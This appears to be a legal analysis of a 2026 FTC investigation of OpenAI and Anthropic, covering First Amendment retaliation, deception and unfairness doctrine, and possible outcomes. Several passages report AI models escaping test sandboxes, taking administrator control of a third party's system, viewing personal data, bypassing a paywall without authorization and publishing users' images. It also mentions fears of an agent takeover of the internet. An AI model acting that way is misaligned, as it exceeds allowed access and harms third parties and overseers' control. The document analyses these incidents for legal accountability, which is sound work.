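The Force also had reasons to be annoyed that were unrelated to Anthropic's politics. The models had used American government systems, and Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September but did not contact the State Department until October 8. In the same statement, the Force told every AI company to report incidents immediately. The Force was less than a week old, so there was no earlier OpenAI case to compare with its treatment of Anthropic.

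### The demands for testimony

The FTC's demands for testimony from Anthropic executives look more suspicious because of their timing. The agency sent them on October 26, the day Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Curi wrote that the administration's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the company's warning in the S-1 that it would face disproportionate scrutiny.

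The demands were not a surprise, because Curi had reported eleven days earlier that the FTC planned to make top AI executives testify. On October 26, the agency's spokesperson said people at other AI companies had also received demands. If that is true, Anthropic's executives were not the only ones the agency wanted to question.

The publicity was less even. The spokesperson confirmed the demands to Anthropic but refused to identify the other recipients, so investors learned only about Anthropic on the day it was trying to sell them shares. There may be an innocent explanation, such as Curi learning about the demands elsewhere and asking the FTC to confirm them. But if the FTC was worried about appearing to single out Anthropic, it could have declined to comment, as agencies usually do about open investigations.

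Anthropic had also given the FTC a new reason for interest the day before, October 25, when it disclosed that Claude had gotten around a paywall and collected voter counts for Georgia without human authorization (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). The disclosure is unlikely to explain the FTC's demands, because the counts were public totals and the FTC had probably drafted the demands before then.

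### What Anthropic told investors

Without naming Trump, Anthropic warned in the S-1 that its views on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action," as Stanciuc reports. The company said it could face enforcement that similar rivals might not face, and listed the FTC's inquiry among its unresolved problems with Washington. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) also quotes the S-1 on the risk of being "disproportionately or selectively targeted."

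Anthropic also warned in its S-1 that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and model changes. Almazora reports that Anthropic disclosed in the same filing that it had delayed training its next major model for more than a month while it improved its protections against theft. Anthropic warned that similar pauses could delay revenue and help its competitors. An FTC order requiring a lab to redesign its safeguards could have a similar effect.

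The S-1 is weak evidence about the FTC's motives. Anthropic's lawyers can infer political hostility from the same public events as everyone else, and they have good reason to warn investors about it even if they think it probably won't affect this investigation. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) described warnings about the government's attitude toward the company on October 2, nearly two weeks before the first CIDs, so those warnings could not have been a response to the demands.

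### Why the FTC might investigate Anthropic anyway

The best evidence against political targeting of Anthropic is the FTC's treatment of OpenAI. The agency's October demands to the two labs covered the same kinds of documents. The FTC has also given OpenAI more attention over the years, opening an investigation of it in 2023 and including it in the 2025 chatbot study, which did not cover Anthropic.

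Anthropic's description of its CID also suggests that the company isn't being politically targeted. According to Almazora, the company said in the S-1 that the FTC wanted material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. If Anthropic suspected political targeting, it would have had an obvious reason to mention any questions about its lobbying or its dispute with the Pentagon. But a one-sentence summary of a 50-page document could have omitted such questions.

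The incidents were also serious. Almazora reports that the test sessions in which Anthropic's models broke out and reached outside systems lasted 10 to 34 hours. An early version of one model found a stored password, took administrator control of a third party's system and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it notified everyone affected and found no sign that the models had tried to evade human oversight, but a consumer protection agency would still want to know how this happened.

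Anthropic's reputation for safety gives the FTC another reason to look closely. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose includes the "responsible development" of advanced AI, and such a company has probably made many safety claims that investigators can check. The FTC could therefore examine Anthropic more closely than its rivals because of statements that also annoy the White House, even if that annoyance didn't influence the agency.

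The demand to OpenAI is stronger evidence that Anthropic is not being singled out than officials' description of the investigation as industry-wide. Officials would probably describe it that way even if they were mainly interested in one company, but pursuing a second large lab just to hide hostility toward Anthropic would take substantial resources.

So the FTC would probably have investigated Anthropic even if Trump liked the company. Politics could still affect what the agency does with the evidence. If it settled with OpenAI on lenient terms and sued Anthropic over similar conduct, the argument that Anthropic was being singled out would be much stronger.

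### Media Matters v. FTC

The First Amendment bars officials from retaliating against someone for protected speech. To win a retaliation claim, the recipient must show that the FTC acted because of that speech and that its action would discourage an ordinary speaker from continuing to speak.

The leading case against Ferguson's FTC involves Media Matters, a liberal nonprofit that monitors conservative media. In 2023, it reported that companies' advertisements on X had appeared next to antisemitic posts. The report angered Elon Musk, who owned X, and he sued the group. On May 20, 2025, the FTC sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand (CID) while investigating whether organizations had illegally coordinated advertising boycotts. Media Matters sued the FTC on June 23, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*.

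The FTC had asked Media Matters for far more than evidence of a boycott. According to an order from the D.C. Circuit (2025), it demanded all of the group's studies of advertising on social media, the data and code needed to replicate them, its regular financial statements and budgets, and all communications about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation. ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* adds that the demand covered newsgathering and editorial decisions.

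In August 2025, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the CID with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. She called the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation." Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack* (2025) reports that she attributed the investigation to "retaliatory animus."

Media Matters had unusually good evidence of motive. Ferguson and others had publicly accused progressives of trying to silence conservatives, and Ferguson had hired senior aides who had attacked Media Matters by name. The FTC had also sent demands to other organizations in the same investigation, but that was not enough for the agency to win. Many of them faced the same political accusation, so they were not a neutral comparison.

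The FTC appealed and asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the injunction during the appeal, but the court refused 2–1 in October 2025. MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters* quotes the majority's reference to "the unique and (thus far) undisputed facts of this case." That wording would let the court rule differently if another recipient had weaker evidence. A panel heard the appeal on April 13, 2026, and "tore into" the FTC's lawyer, according to *DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe* (Dreid, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December, so the demand remains blocked.

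### NewsGuard's lawsuit

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news websites, has brought a similar case. Some advertisers use its ratings to avoid advertising on unreliable sites, and conservative outlets have complained that the ratings are biased. The FTC sent NewsGuard a CID in the same boycott investigation, demanding a very broad set of records about its ratings and business.

NewsGuard's lawsuit also challenges the FTC's settlement with Omnicom, an advertising company that wanted to buy its rival Interpublic. The settlement restricts Omnicom's use of lists that steer advertising away from publishers because of their viewpoints. NewsGuard argues that the FTC wrote the settlement to stop Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings, and that this punishes NewsGuard for its speech by taking away customers.

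The case reached the D.C. Circuit in early October 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what kind of harm the investigation and the settlement had caused. As of early December, they do not appear to have ruled. Harm matters because, even with good evidence of retaliation, a recipient normally can't get a preliminary injunction without showing that it would suffer lasting harm before the case ended.

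### Whether Anthropic could win

Anthropic could easily show that it has engaged in protected speech, since it has published policy proposals, lobbied Congress and sued the government. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising, so the FTC could easily defend a request for Claude's marketing materials. It would have a much harder time defending a request for Amodei's correspondence with senators about AI regulation.

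Harm would be harder to prove. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic told investors it expects to continue its political advocacy, and FTC lawyers would surely quote that in court. A judge would ask whether the demand would discourage an ordinary speaker, so Anthropic's persistence would not automatically defeat its claim, but it could make an urgent injunction harder to justify. Anthropic might have a stronger case that the investigation frightened off customers or investors, if some of them would confirm it.

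Motive would be the biggest obstacle to showing that Anthropic is being singled out. Trump and Hegseth have made their dislike of Anthropic obvious, but neither of them signed the CID. Ferguson has not publicly attacked the company by name. In September he said his "alarm bells go off" when companies request both regulation and an antitrust exemption. That is probably the closest he has come, but he was criticizing a policy proposal that OpenAI's chief executive also partly supported.

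The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* might help Anthropic argue that it is being singled out. Before June 2026, the FTC could say that its commissioners were legally independent of the president, so his grudges should not be attributed to them. The decision lets him fire them at will, so Anthropic could now argue that his hostility is relevant to what they do. No court appears to have accepted that argument in a case about an FTC subpoena, and a judge would probably still want evidence that Trump or his staff influenced this investigation.

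Such evidence might include a message from the White House asking Ferguson to pursue Anthropic, an internal memo recommending tougher treatment for it than for OpenAI, or testimony from FTC staff that their superiors had added Anthropic to the investigation for political reasons. It is hard to get because judges are reluctant to let companies search an agency's internal files without some prior sign of bad faith.

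Even with a damaging message, Anthropic could lose a retaliation claim. Under *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle*, a 1977 Supreme Court case, the government can defeat such a claim by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. The FTC would point to the break-ins and to the similar civil investigative demand sent to OpenAI. Media Matters faced less of this problem because it had not disclosed any incidents that would explain the FTC's interest.

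The law is also less settled than Media Matters' success suggests. People who claim that officials prosecuted them in retaliation for speech generally have to show that the charges lacked probable cause. The Supreme Court established that rule in *Hartman v. Moore* (2006) and left open whether a retaliatory investigation can violate the Constitution by itself. Judge Sooknanan did not hold Media Matters to such a strict test. If the Supreme Court applied a similar test to challenges to subpoenas, Anthropic would have very little chance of winning, because its own disclosures gave the FTC reasons to investigate.

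Winning an injunction against the CID might not achieve much either, because it would not necessarily stop the FTC from sending a narrower CID, getting records from other organizations or suing. Techdirt points out that the FTC sued the transgender health group WPATH only a month after a federal court found that the agency's investigation violated the First Amendment.

After Media Matters won its injunction, its president, Angelo Carusone, praised "fighting over folding" in a Media Matters statement. But a second constitutional lawsuit against the government could damage a company selling shares to the public more than answering questions about its privacy policy would. Anthropic does not appear to have sued the FTC by early December.

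Anthropic would have a better case if the FTC later treated it much more harshly than OpenAI for similar conduct. It could then raise the disparity in court, and the FTC could no longer cite its treatment of OpenAI as its main defense. If the FTC wanted to avoid this argument, it would have a reason to treat the two labs alike, whether it sued or settled.

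## What the FTC would have to prove

If the FTC sues OpenAI or Anthropic, it will need evidence that the company broke the law, whatever the White House thinks of the company. The commissioners can file a case once they have "reason to believe" that a company has acted deceptively or unfairly. To win in court, the agency has to show that the company more likely than not did so.

Deception is usually easier to prove because the FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. Unfairness covers more conduct, including carelessness in areas where a lab made no claims, but the FTC must show that the conduct caused or is likely to cause substantial injury. No court appears to have decided a contested FTC case about AI safety under either test, so the closest precedents involve hotel computers, weapons scanners and tractors.

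### The deception test

The test for deception comes from a letter that the FTC (1983) sent to the chairman of a House committee. It has three elements:

- A company must make a representation or omission, or engage in a practice, that is "likely to mislead the consumer."
- The consumer must be acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company targets a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers an ordinary member of that group.
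- The claim or omission must be material, which means that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone or that anyone believed the claim. It presumes that express claims are material, and it usually presumes the same about safety claims. A false headline may be deceptive even if the fine print is accurate.

The FTC generally ignores obvious exaggeration and honest opinions, but it interprets both exceptions narrowly. It once rejected a seller's argument that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was harmless exaggeration. An opinion can also be deceptive if the speaker doesn't hold it. If a lab's executives said they believed a model was safe while telling each other the opposite, they couldn't defend the statement as an opinion.

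The FTC's Statement on Advertising Substantiation, which the agency applies alongside the 1983 letter, also requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The evidence needed depends partly on how much harm a false claim could do and what experts would consider adequate. An unsupported claim can be deceptive even if it turns out to be true. A lab that advertised secure containment without testing it could therefore lose even if no agent had ever escaped.

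### The unfairness test

Congress wrote the unfairness test into the FTC Act in 1994, as 15 U.S.C. 45(n). Under that test, the FTC has to prove that a practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers," that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the injury is not "outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition."

The law also limits arguments from public policy. The FTC can use established policies as evidence, but they "may not serve as a primary basis" for its decision. For example, it could cite computer crime laws to help show that break-ins cause harm, but it couldn't win just by arguing that the country needs safe AI.

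Congress had reason to worry about broad readings of "unfair." In 1964, the FTC announced a test based on whether a practice offended public policy, was immoral, or injured consumers. According to a history published by the FTC (2003), the agency rarely used its unfairness power until 1972, perhaps because Congress had reacted badly. The Supreme Court then appeared to approve the test, and the FTC began a controversial campaign against advertising to children. Under pressure from Congress, the agency issued a narrower statement in 1980, which the 1994 law largely adopted.

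In the 1980 statement, the FTC says that substantial injury usually means lost money, although "unwarranted health and safety risks" can also qualify. A small harm to many people can be enough, and so can "a significant risk of concrete harm." Speculative harm isn't enough, and emotional distress usually isn't either. The FTC must also consider the burden a remedy would place on society, including any reduction in the incentive to innovate. The labs would surely emphasize that burden to an administration that wants the US to dominate AI.

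### A product advertised as safe

The FTC's easiest case would be against a lab that sold an agent as safe to trust with private files even though the lab's own tests had shown that the agent sometimes sent such files to strangers. The lab would have made an express safety claim, and its test results would show that it had no reasonable basis for the claim.

The closest precedent is the FTC's 2024 case against Evolv, which sold AI weapons scanners to schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv promised to detect all weapons, but that its scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. After school officials made the scanner more sensitive, its false alarm rate reached 50%.

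Evolv also advertised that a "fully independent" organization had validated its scanners. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) supported a second deception claim over this advertising. According to the complaint, Evolv had helped design the tests and worked with the organization to remove negative findings from its report. A lab could face nearly the same claim if it told customers that METR or one of its new auditors had independently approved a model when the lab had secretly edited the findings.

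Evolv settled, so no judge ruled on the FTC's argument. Evolv's claims were also unusually easy to check, because a test can show whether a scanner detects a knife.

The FTC would have the least trouble proving materiality, because customers care whether a product will expose their files. It would have the most trouble finding a claim that was clearly false. Labs more often say that they take safety seriously or that a new model is their safest yet, which could be true even if the model is dangerous. They also publish system cards that describe many of their models' failures. The FTC could reply that ordinary customers read the advertisement, not a long technical document.

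The advertisement and the test results also have to be about the same thing. A customer who reads that ChatGPT is safe probably takes that to mean using it won't hurt them, not that OpenAI can contain an unreleased model. The attack on Hugging Face therefore doesn't by itself make an advertisement for ChatGPT false.

The FTC could also argue that a lab deceived customers by failing to disclose information. In its July 2026 proposal on AI accuracy, the FTC already argues that AI companies make implicit claims about how suitable their systems are for various tasks. But a company doesn't have to disclose everything a buyer might like to know.

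*International Harvester* (1984) shows that the FTC can act against a company for failing to warn of a danger, even if the company made no false claim. The company sold more than a million tractors that could spray hot fuel when someone opened the tank, and it didn't adequately warn farmers. About a dozen people suffered burns, and one died. The Commission decided that the company's silence wasn't deceptive, because the risk to any one buyer was so small, but that it was unfair, because the injuries were severe, farmers couldn't avoid a danger they didn't know about, and a warning would have cost little.

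The FTC could similarly bring an unfairness claim against a lab that sold an agent with a dangerous defect it never disclosed. It could most easily show that customers had no way to avoid the harm, but it would have the most trouble proving substantial injury if nobody had yet been hurt.

### A break-in during testing

The Hugging Face attack would be much harder to turn into a case. It would support a deception claim only if OpenAI had misled customers about how it contained its agents. If OpenAI had promised that its agents couldn't get out, the FTC could most easily prove that the promise was false. It would have the most trouble proving that the promise was material, since most people don't choose a chatbot for its developer's test procedures. Without a false claim, the FTC would have to prove unfairness.

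Section 5 probably covers internal testing. It applies to acts or practices "in or affecting commerce" (Congress added "or affecting" in 1975) and doesn't require a sale. If a company tests a commercial model and the model breaks into another company's servers, it is hard to argue that commerce was unaffected.

The main precedent on careless security is the Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). The FTC sued the hotel company after hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment card information from more than 619,000 people, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that Wyndham let hotels store card numbers unencrypted, and that one hotel's system used "micros" as both its username and its password. Guests would not have seen these practices, but the court let the FTC challenge them as unfair.

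Wyndham argued that it couldn't have treated customers unfairly when it was the victim of criminals. The court replied that a company can be responsible for harm it should have foreseen, even if someone else commits the crime. OpenAI would find it even harder to blame outsiders, because it was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI could still argue that nobody expected the attack. The Third Circuit thought that excuse would be particularly implausible for the second and third attacks on Wyndham. Similarly, a lab would struggle to call a break-in unforeseeable if it happened after OpenAI's July 21 disclosure.

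The FTC would have the most trouble proving injury to consumers. Hugging Face presumably spent money cleaning up after the attack, but it's a company, and OpenAI wasn't selling it anything during the test.

The FTC often treats organizations as consumers. Ferguson called Evolv's customers consumers, though they included schools and hospitals, and a federal court in Illinois accepted in 2008 that small businesses and churches could qualify. The injured party doesn't have to be a customer, either. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against a company whose website let fraudsters create checks on strangers' bank accounts. But those precedents don't clearly cover a large business that had no dealings with the company that injured it.

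The FTC would do better to look for harm to Hugging Face's users. If the agents had exposed users' private files or passwords, the case would look much more like *Wyndham*.

The images that OpenAI's agents posted on outside websites would make an easier case because they came from ChatGPT users. The agency could cite its 2016 decision against LabMD, a medical testing company that had exposed patients' records. EPIC, a privacy group, quotes the Commission's conclusion that disclosing sensitive medical information is "in and of itself a substantial injury." A private photo could be just as sensitive, but a picture of someone's lunch wouldn't be. An appeals court later threw out the order against LabMD as too vague, which weakens the precedent.

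The strongest element in either case would be that the victims couldn't reasonably avoid the harm. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its models. ChatGPT users could opt out of having their images used for training, but they had no reason to expect an agent to publish them.

A lab would argue that the benefits of testing outweigh the harm because testing can reveal a dangerous model before the public uses it. But the FTC would ask a court to weigh the benefits of the careless practice, not of testing in general. In *Wyndham*, the court described this as comparing the likely harm to consumers with the cost of better security. In Anthropic's break-ins, the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake, so it is hard to see what benefit the connection provided.

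Some victims were abroad, including Australia's healthcare statistics agency. Section 5 currently covers foreign victims if important parts of the conduct happened in the United States. That provision is due to expire on September 30, 2027, which could complicate the case if the FTC takes two years to prepare it.

*Wyndham* also has limits as a precedent. The court accepted the FTC's allegations as true because the case was at an early stage, and it declined to decide whether they were detailed enough to support an unfairness claim. Wyndham settled in December 2015, before trial. The ruling isn't binding in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered.

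### A broken safety promise

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy publicly describe how each company will handle dangerous models. If a lab promised to run a safety test before releasing a model and then skipped it, the FTC could call the promise deceptive.

The FTC has enforced privacy policies this way since the late 1990s. Wyndham's policy, for example, said that the company used "industry standard practices", including encryption and firewalls, to protect customers' information. The FTC alleged that the company didn't.

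A broken promise can support an unfairness claim too. The Third Circuit found it plausible that Wyndham's guests couldn't avoid the harm partly because the company's privacy policy had misled them. A lab's safety policy could likewise make harm hard to avoid if it persuaded businesses to trust the lab's agents. Avoidability would then be the strongest part of the unfairness claim, and injury would again be the weakest, because skipping a test doesn't hurt anyone if the model turns out to be harmless.

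The strongest element of a deception case would be the representation, because the FTC could compare a written promise with what the lab did. The weakest would be materiality, because very few ChatGPT subscribers have read the Preparedness Framework. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but a judge might hesitate to apply that presumption to a technical policy aimed mainly at researchers and governments. Business customers could provide better evidence of materiality, especially if they had asked about the policy before buying.

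A promise about the future isn't deceptive just because the company later changes its mind. A lab could revise its policy before releasing a model and tell customers what had changed. The FTC would have a much better case if the lab stopped following the promise but left it on its website.

The White House Accord is harder to use, but a case based on it might still succeed, because the FTC has enforced a voluntary pledge through Section 5 before. Under the Safe Harbor program, which began in 2000, American companies could promise to follow European privacy principles. The FTC sued companies that falsely claimed to be members.

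The Accord is only partly comparable to Safe Harbor. Companies had to certify publicly that they followed the Safe Harbor principles, and the US government had told Europe that the FTC would enforce their promises. By contrast, The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the Accord sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it.

The Accord's wording is also vague. It calls for "robust internal controls", and a lab could claim that almost any serious effort was robust. The commitments the companies made on December 3 are easier to check. For example, the FTC could find out whether a company that agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31 had done so.

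Even then, the companies made those commitments to the White House, not to customers. The FTC would probably need an advertisement, blog post or sales presentation in which a lab told customers it was following the Accord. If a lab made the claim only to investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission would be the more natural agency to act.

The Accord wouldn't help the FTC much as a source of public policy in an unfairness case either. Under the 1980 statement, that policy should come from formal sources such as statutes and court decisions, and the Accord is a one-page voluntary agreement. The FTC could still use the Accord as evidence that the labs considered certain precautions reasonable.

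### A chatbot that harms a child

If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to attempt suicide, substantial injury would be the strongest element of an unfairness case. The FTC would have more difficulty proving it if the teenager had only become upset or dependent on the chatbot, because the agency doesn't ordinarily count emotional harm as substantial injury.

The FTC has treated a physical danger to children as unfair before. In 1973, it settled a case against Philip Morris over the distribution of free razor blades in a way that let small children get hold of them. The 1980 statement cites that case as an example of an unwarranted safety risk. A chatbot is a less obvious danger than a razor blade, but the FTC could similarly argue that a company had made it too easy for children to reach something harmful.

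Causation would be the weakest element. Suicide usually has several causes, and a lab could point to a teenager's earlier depression or to messages in which the chatbot recommended a crisis line. But the FTC wouldn't have to rely on one death. If the lab's data showed that its safeguards often failed in long conversations with troubled teenagers, the agency could argue that the product was likely to injure some of them.

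The company would also argue that parents could have prevented the harm by supervising their children. That argument would be less persuasive if the child had talked to the chatbot alone at night, or if the company had told parents that its safety controls would protect their children. As for benefits, many children use chatbots for homework, but the FTC could argue that better safeguards would preserve most of that benefit.

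Deception may be the better route. The FTC (2025) lists its case against NGL Labs, which offered an anonymous messaging app, among its AI enforcement work. NGL allegedly claimed that its AI moderation filtered out cyberbullying when it didn't, and the settlement banned it from offering anonymous messaging apps to anyone under 18. Ferguson supported the case, but cautioned that marketing such an app to teenagers isn't always illegal.

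The FTC could fairly easily argue that a false assurance to parents was material, because it concerns their children's safety. It would have the most trouble finding a specific assurance that was false, since a company could say it had promised only to reduce the risk. State attorneys general have already tried this approach against OpenAI. Curi reports that a group of them sued the company on October 14 for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

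A deception case would also make it harder for the company to invoke the First Amendment, which does not protect false advertising. If the FTC instead blamed a chatbot's answers for a child's death, the company could argue that those answers were protected speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, but the question remains unsettled.

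### Whether Section 5 is a safety law

The labs' lawyers could argue that Congress never made the FTC a safety regulator for AI. Other agencies have specific powers to set safety standards for cars and medicines, but the FTC has no comparable power over AI models. Ferguson has often agreed that the FTC shouldn't regulate AI in general. The ACLU (2026), in a comment on his policy proposal, quotes him saying that the Commission will "leave the legislating" to Congress and the states.

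The FTC doesn't have to regulate an industry to sue a company for injuring consumers. Congress left "unfair" undefined in 1914 because it couldn't list every harmful practice. The FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness explicitly includes health and safety risks. It suggests that the FTC might stay out if another agency has primary responsibility for a safety problem, but no federal agency currently has that role for AI.

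Wyndham made a similar objection, warning that the FTC would soon be suing supermarkets that were "sloppy about sweeping up banana peels." The Third Circuit called this alarmist and replied that a supermarket with enough banana peels on the floor to make 619,000 customers fall should hardly be immune. That reply works well when a company has injured thousands of people, but it would help the FTC much less in a suit over a break-in that harmed no consumers.

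### The risk of a future catastrophe

Many of the greatest fears about AI concern disasters that haven't happened. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports Dario Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year. Such a takeover would injure consumers, but the FTC would have to show that a particular lab's conduct was likely to cause it.

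Courts have been skeptical of cases about harm that might happen later. In 2017, a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed an unfairness claim against D-Link, which made routers and cameras that the FTC said hackers could easily break into, because the agency hadn't identified anyone who had lost money or private data. The judge let several of the FTC's deception claims continue. An appeals court that temporarily suspended the LabMD order in 2016 also doubted that something with a low probability could be "likely."

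The FTC can reply that it doesn't have to wait for a disaster. The Third Circuit wrote that a practice can be unfair before anyone is hurt, and the 1980 statement allows a case over a significant risk of concrete harm. *International Harvester* shows that a small chance of a terrible injury can matter, although in that case people had already suffered burns.

This reply works for a specific danger that the FTC can demonstrate, such as an agent that repeatedly leaks bank details in tests, but poorly for the end of the internet, because experts disagree about how likely that is and what would cause it. Amodei's warnings could help the FTC show that Anthropic knew its agents might escape, but a warning about what future AI could do doesn't prove that one lab's security failure is likely to cause a catastrophe.

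If a lab lied to customers about a catastrophic risk, the FTC could allege deception. It would have to prove that the lie was likely to influence them, but it wouldn't need to prove that the catastrophe was likely to happen.

### How courts read old laws

Judges have become less willing to let agencies claim new powers under old laws. In 2022, the Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. Two years later, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws.

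In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the FTC's longstanding claim that one section of the FTC Act let it obtain money from companies for past violations. Ferguson wrote in his Evolv statement that the Court "rightly" rejected it.

These rulings would be a serious problem for the FTC if it used Section 5 to make every lab prove its models were safe before release. They would matter much less if it sued one lab for lying to its customers, a sort of case it has brought for decades. An unfairness case over careless testing would fall somewhere in between. The FTC could make that case look less ambitious by focusing on basic mistakes, such as leaving a test machine connected to the internet, instead of asking a judge to decide how a lab should contain its most advanced models.

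*Wyndham* would help the FTC with this argument too. The hotel company relied on a 2000 case in which the Supreme Court had refused to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. The agency had said for decades that it lacked this power, and Congress had passed six tobacco laws in the meantime. The Third Circuit found nothing comparable in cybersecurity, and it gave little weight to bills that Congress had considered but not passed. Congress has passed even less law specifically about AI safety than about cybersecurity.

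A lab might also argue that nobody told it what precautions Section 5 required. The Third Circuit noted that a civil law regulating business gives too little notice only if it is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all." That standard is hard for a company to meet, particularly if it has already suffered a break-in and failed to fix the cause.

The labs would have better material in Ferguson's own statements, such as his 2024 remark that Congress had not given the FTC "the power to regulate AI." Wyndham tried a similar argument, citing reports from 1998 and 2000 in which the FTC admitted that it couldn't force companies to adopt broad privacy policies. The court saw no contradiction between that admission and a lawsuit over a specific injury, so Ferguson could probably explain his remark the same way.

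He might have more trouble explaining his proposed policy on AI accuracy. The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the policy exceeds the FTC's authority under Section 5. The labs could use the proposal to portray a safety lawsuit as part of a wider attempt to control AI through an old consumer protection law.

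## What the investigation can end in

Few FTC investigations end in a judge's ruling. Staff drop many of them, and companies settle most of the rest. For OpenAI and Anthropic, this one could end in anything from a short letter to an order that binds them for 20 years. Either company would probably avoid a large fine the first time, because Congress mostly reserved fines for companies that break a specific rule or an earlier order.

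### Silence or a closing letter

Senior FTC staff can close an investigation without a vote. They sometimes send the company a closing letter, and the agency publishes some of these. In the letter, staff usually warn that the decision isn't a finding that the company obeyed the law and that the FTC may return to the matter. In other cases, staff simply stop asking questions.

FTC staff sent Morgan Stanley a closing letter in 2015, after an employee copied clients' information to a personal website and some of it appeared elsewhere online. Staff found that the bank had sensible policies against such copying but had incorrectly set up the access controls on a narrow group of reports. The bank fixed the mistake promptly, and staff closed the investigation.

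Anthropic could make a similar argument, since its break-ins also began with a setup error. Almazora reports that the company has since suspended some cybersecurity tests on unreleased models and paused some of its riskier training environments. But Anthropic took months to notice the break-ins, so FTC staff would have to decide whether its controls were good.

The FTC's 2023 investigation of OpenAI shows how little the public may learn. The Washington Post revealed it on July 13, 2023, by publishing the agency's civil investigative demand (CID). Hamilton (2023) reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* that the agency was looking at whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection law by scraping public data and publishing false information. According to Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023), the demand covered privacy, data security, and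 "risks of harm to consumers, including reputational harm." Reputational harm here refers to harm to people about whom ChatGPT had made things up.

In a September 2023 letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), a senator cited the investigation as evidence that Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, intended to police AI aggressively without explicit permission from Congress.

More than three years after the demand, no complaint, settlement or closing letter appears to have become public. The FTC may have closed the case, perhaps during the review of old investigations that the AI Action Plan called for. It may also have left the case open or merged it into the 2026 investigation, which covers some of the same subjects. OpenAI presumably knows what happened but has no duty to announce it.

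The new investigation would be harder to close quietly because the FTC has repeatedly confirmed it to reporters. Anthropic has also described the investigation to investors as a risk, so it would probably have to tell them if the FTC closed its case. A closing letter wouldn't require either lab to change anything, though a lab might make changes beforehand to get one.

### A public report

The FTC could publish what it has learned about AI labs without accusing any of them. It usually does this through a Section 6(b) study. The commissioners vote to send orders to a group of companies, staff analyze the answers, and the commissioners vote again on whether to publish.

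These studies can take years. The FTC ordered nine social media and video streaming companies to answer questions in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. A study of big technology companies' investments in AI developers took only a year, from January 2024 to January 2025. It covered OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the FTC's summary of its AI work under Khan. The FTC has not published a report from its companion chatbot study after almost 15 months.

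The agency can move faster if it publishes unfinished work. It released early findings on surveillance pricing (using people's personal data to set the prices they see) six months after ordering companies to answer questions. Ferguson voted against releasing them and complained that the majority was rushing, so he would have trouble justifying a similarly hasty report on AI labs.

The FTC also can't just turn the files from its current investigation into a report. The confidentiality rules for CID material generally prevent the agency from showing the documents to outsiders without the company's consent. The FTC can publish general results if it doesn't reveal trade secrets or confidential business information. But only two companies are known to have received document demands, so readers could often guess which one a general statement described.

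The agency could instead send the labs new orders under Section 6(b) and ask many of the same questions. It would still have to protect confidential business information, but it could write the questions with publication in mind and combine answers from more companies. To put identical questions to ten or more companies, it would generally need approval from the White House budget office under a law meant to limit government paperwork. The FTC usually avoids this by sending orders to nine or fewer.

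A report wouldn't force a lab to do anything. The 2025 report on AI investments described Anthropic's deals with Amazon and Google, and OpenAI's deals with Microsoft. The FTC doesn't appear to have sued over any of them. A report on safety incidents might be more useful to other people, such as customers deciding which lab to trust, or lawyers already suing one.

### How a consent order works

If FTC staff think they have a case, they usually show the company a draft complaint and a proposed consent order, and the two sides negotiate over both. The company can ask to meet the head of the consumer protection bureau and the commissioners to argue for softer terms or no case. The talks have no deadline and can take weeks or many months.

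Once the company signs, the commissioners vote on whether to accept the agreement. With only Ferguson and Meador in office, both would have to support it. The FTC then publishes the agreement for 30 days of public comment. After that, the commissioners vote again on whether to make it final, change it or withdraw it. In the Rytr case, the final order came about three months after the announcement. The company usually admits no wrongdoing, but it gives up its right to challenge the order in court.

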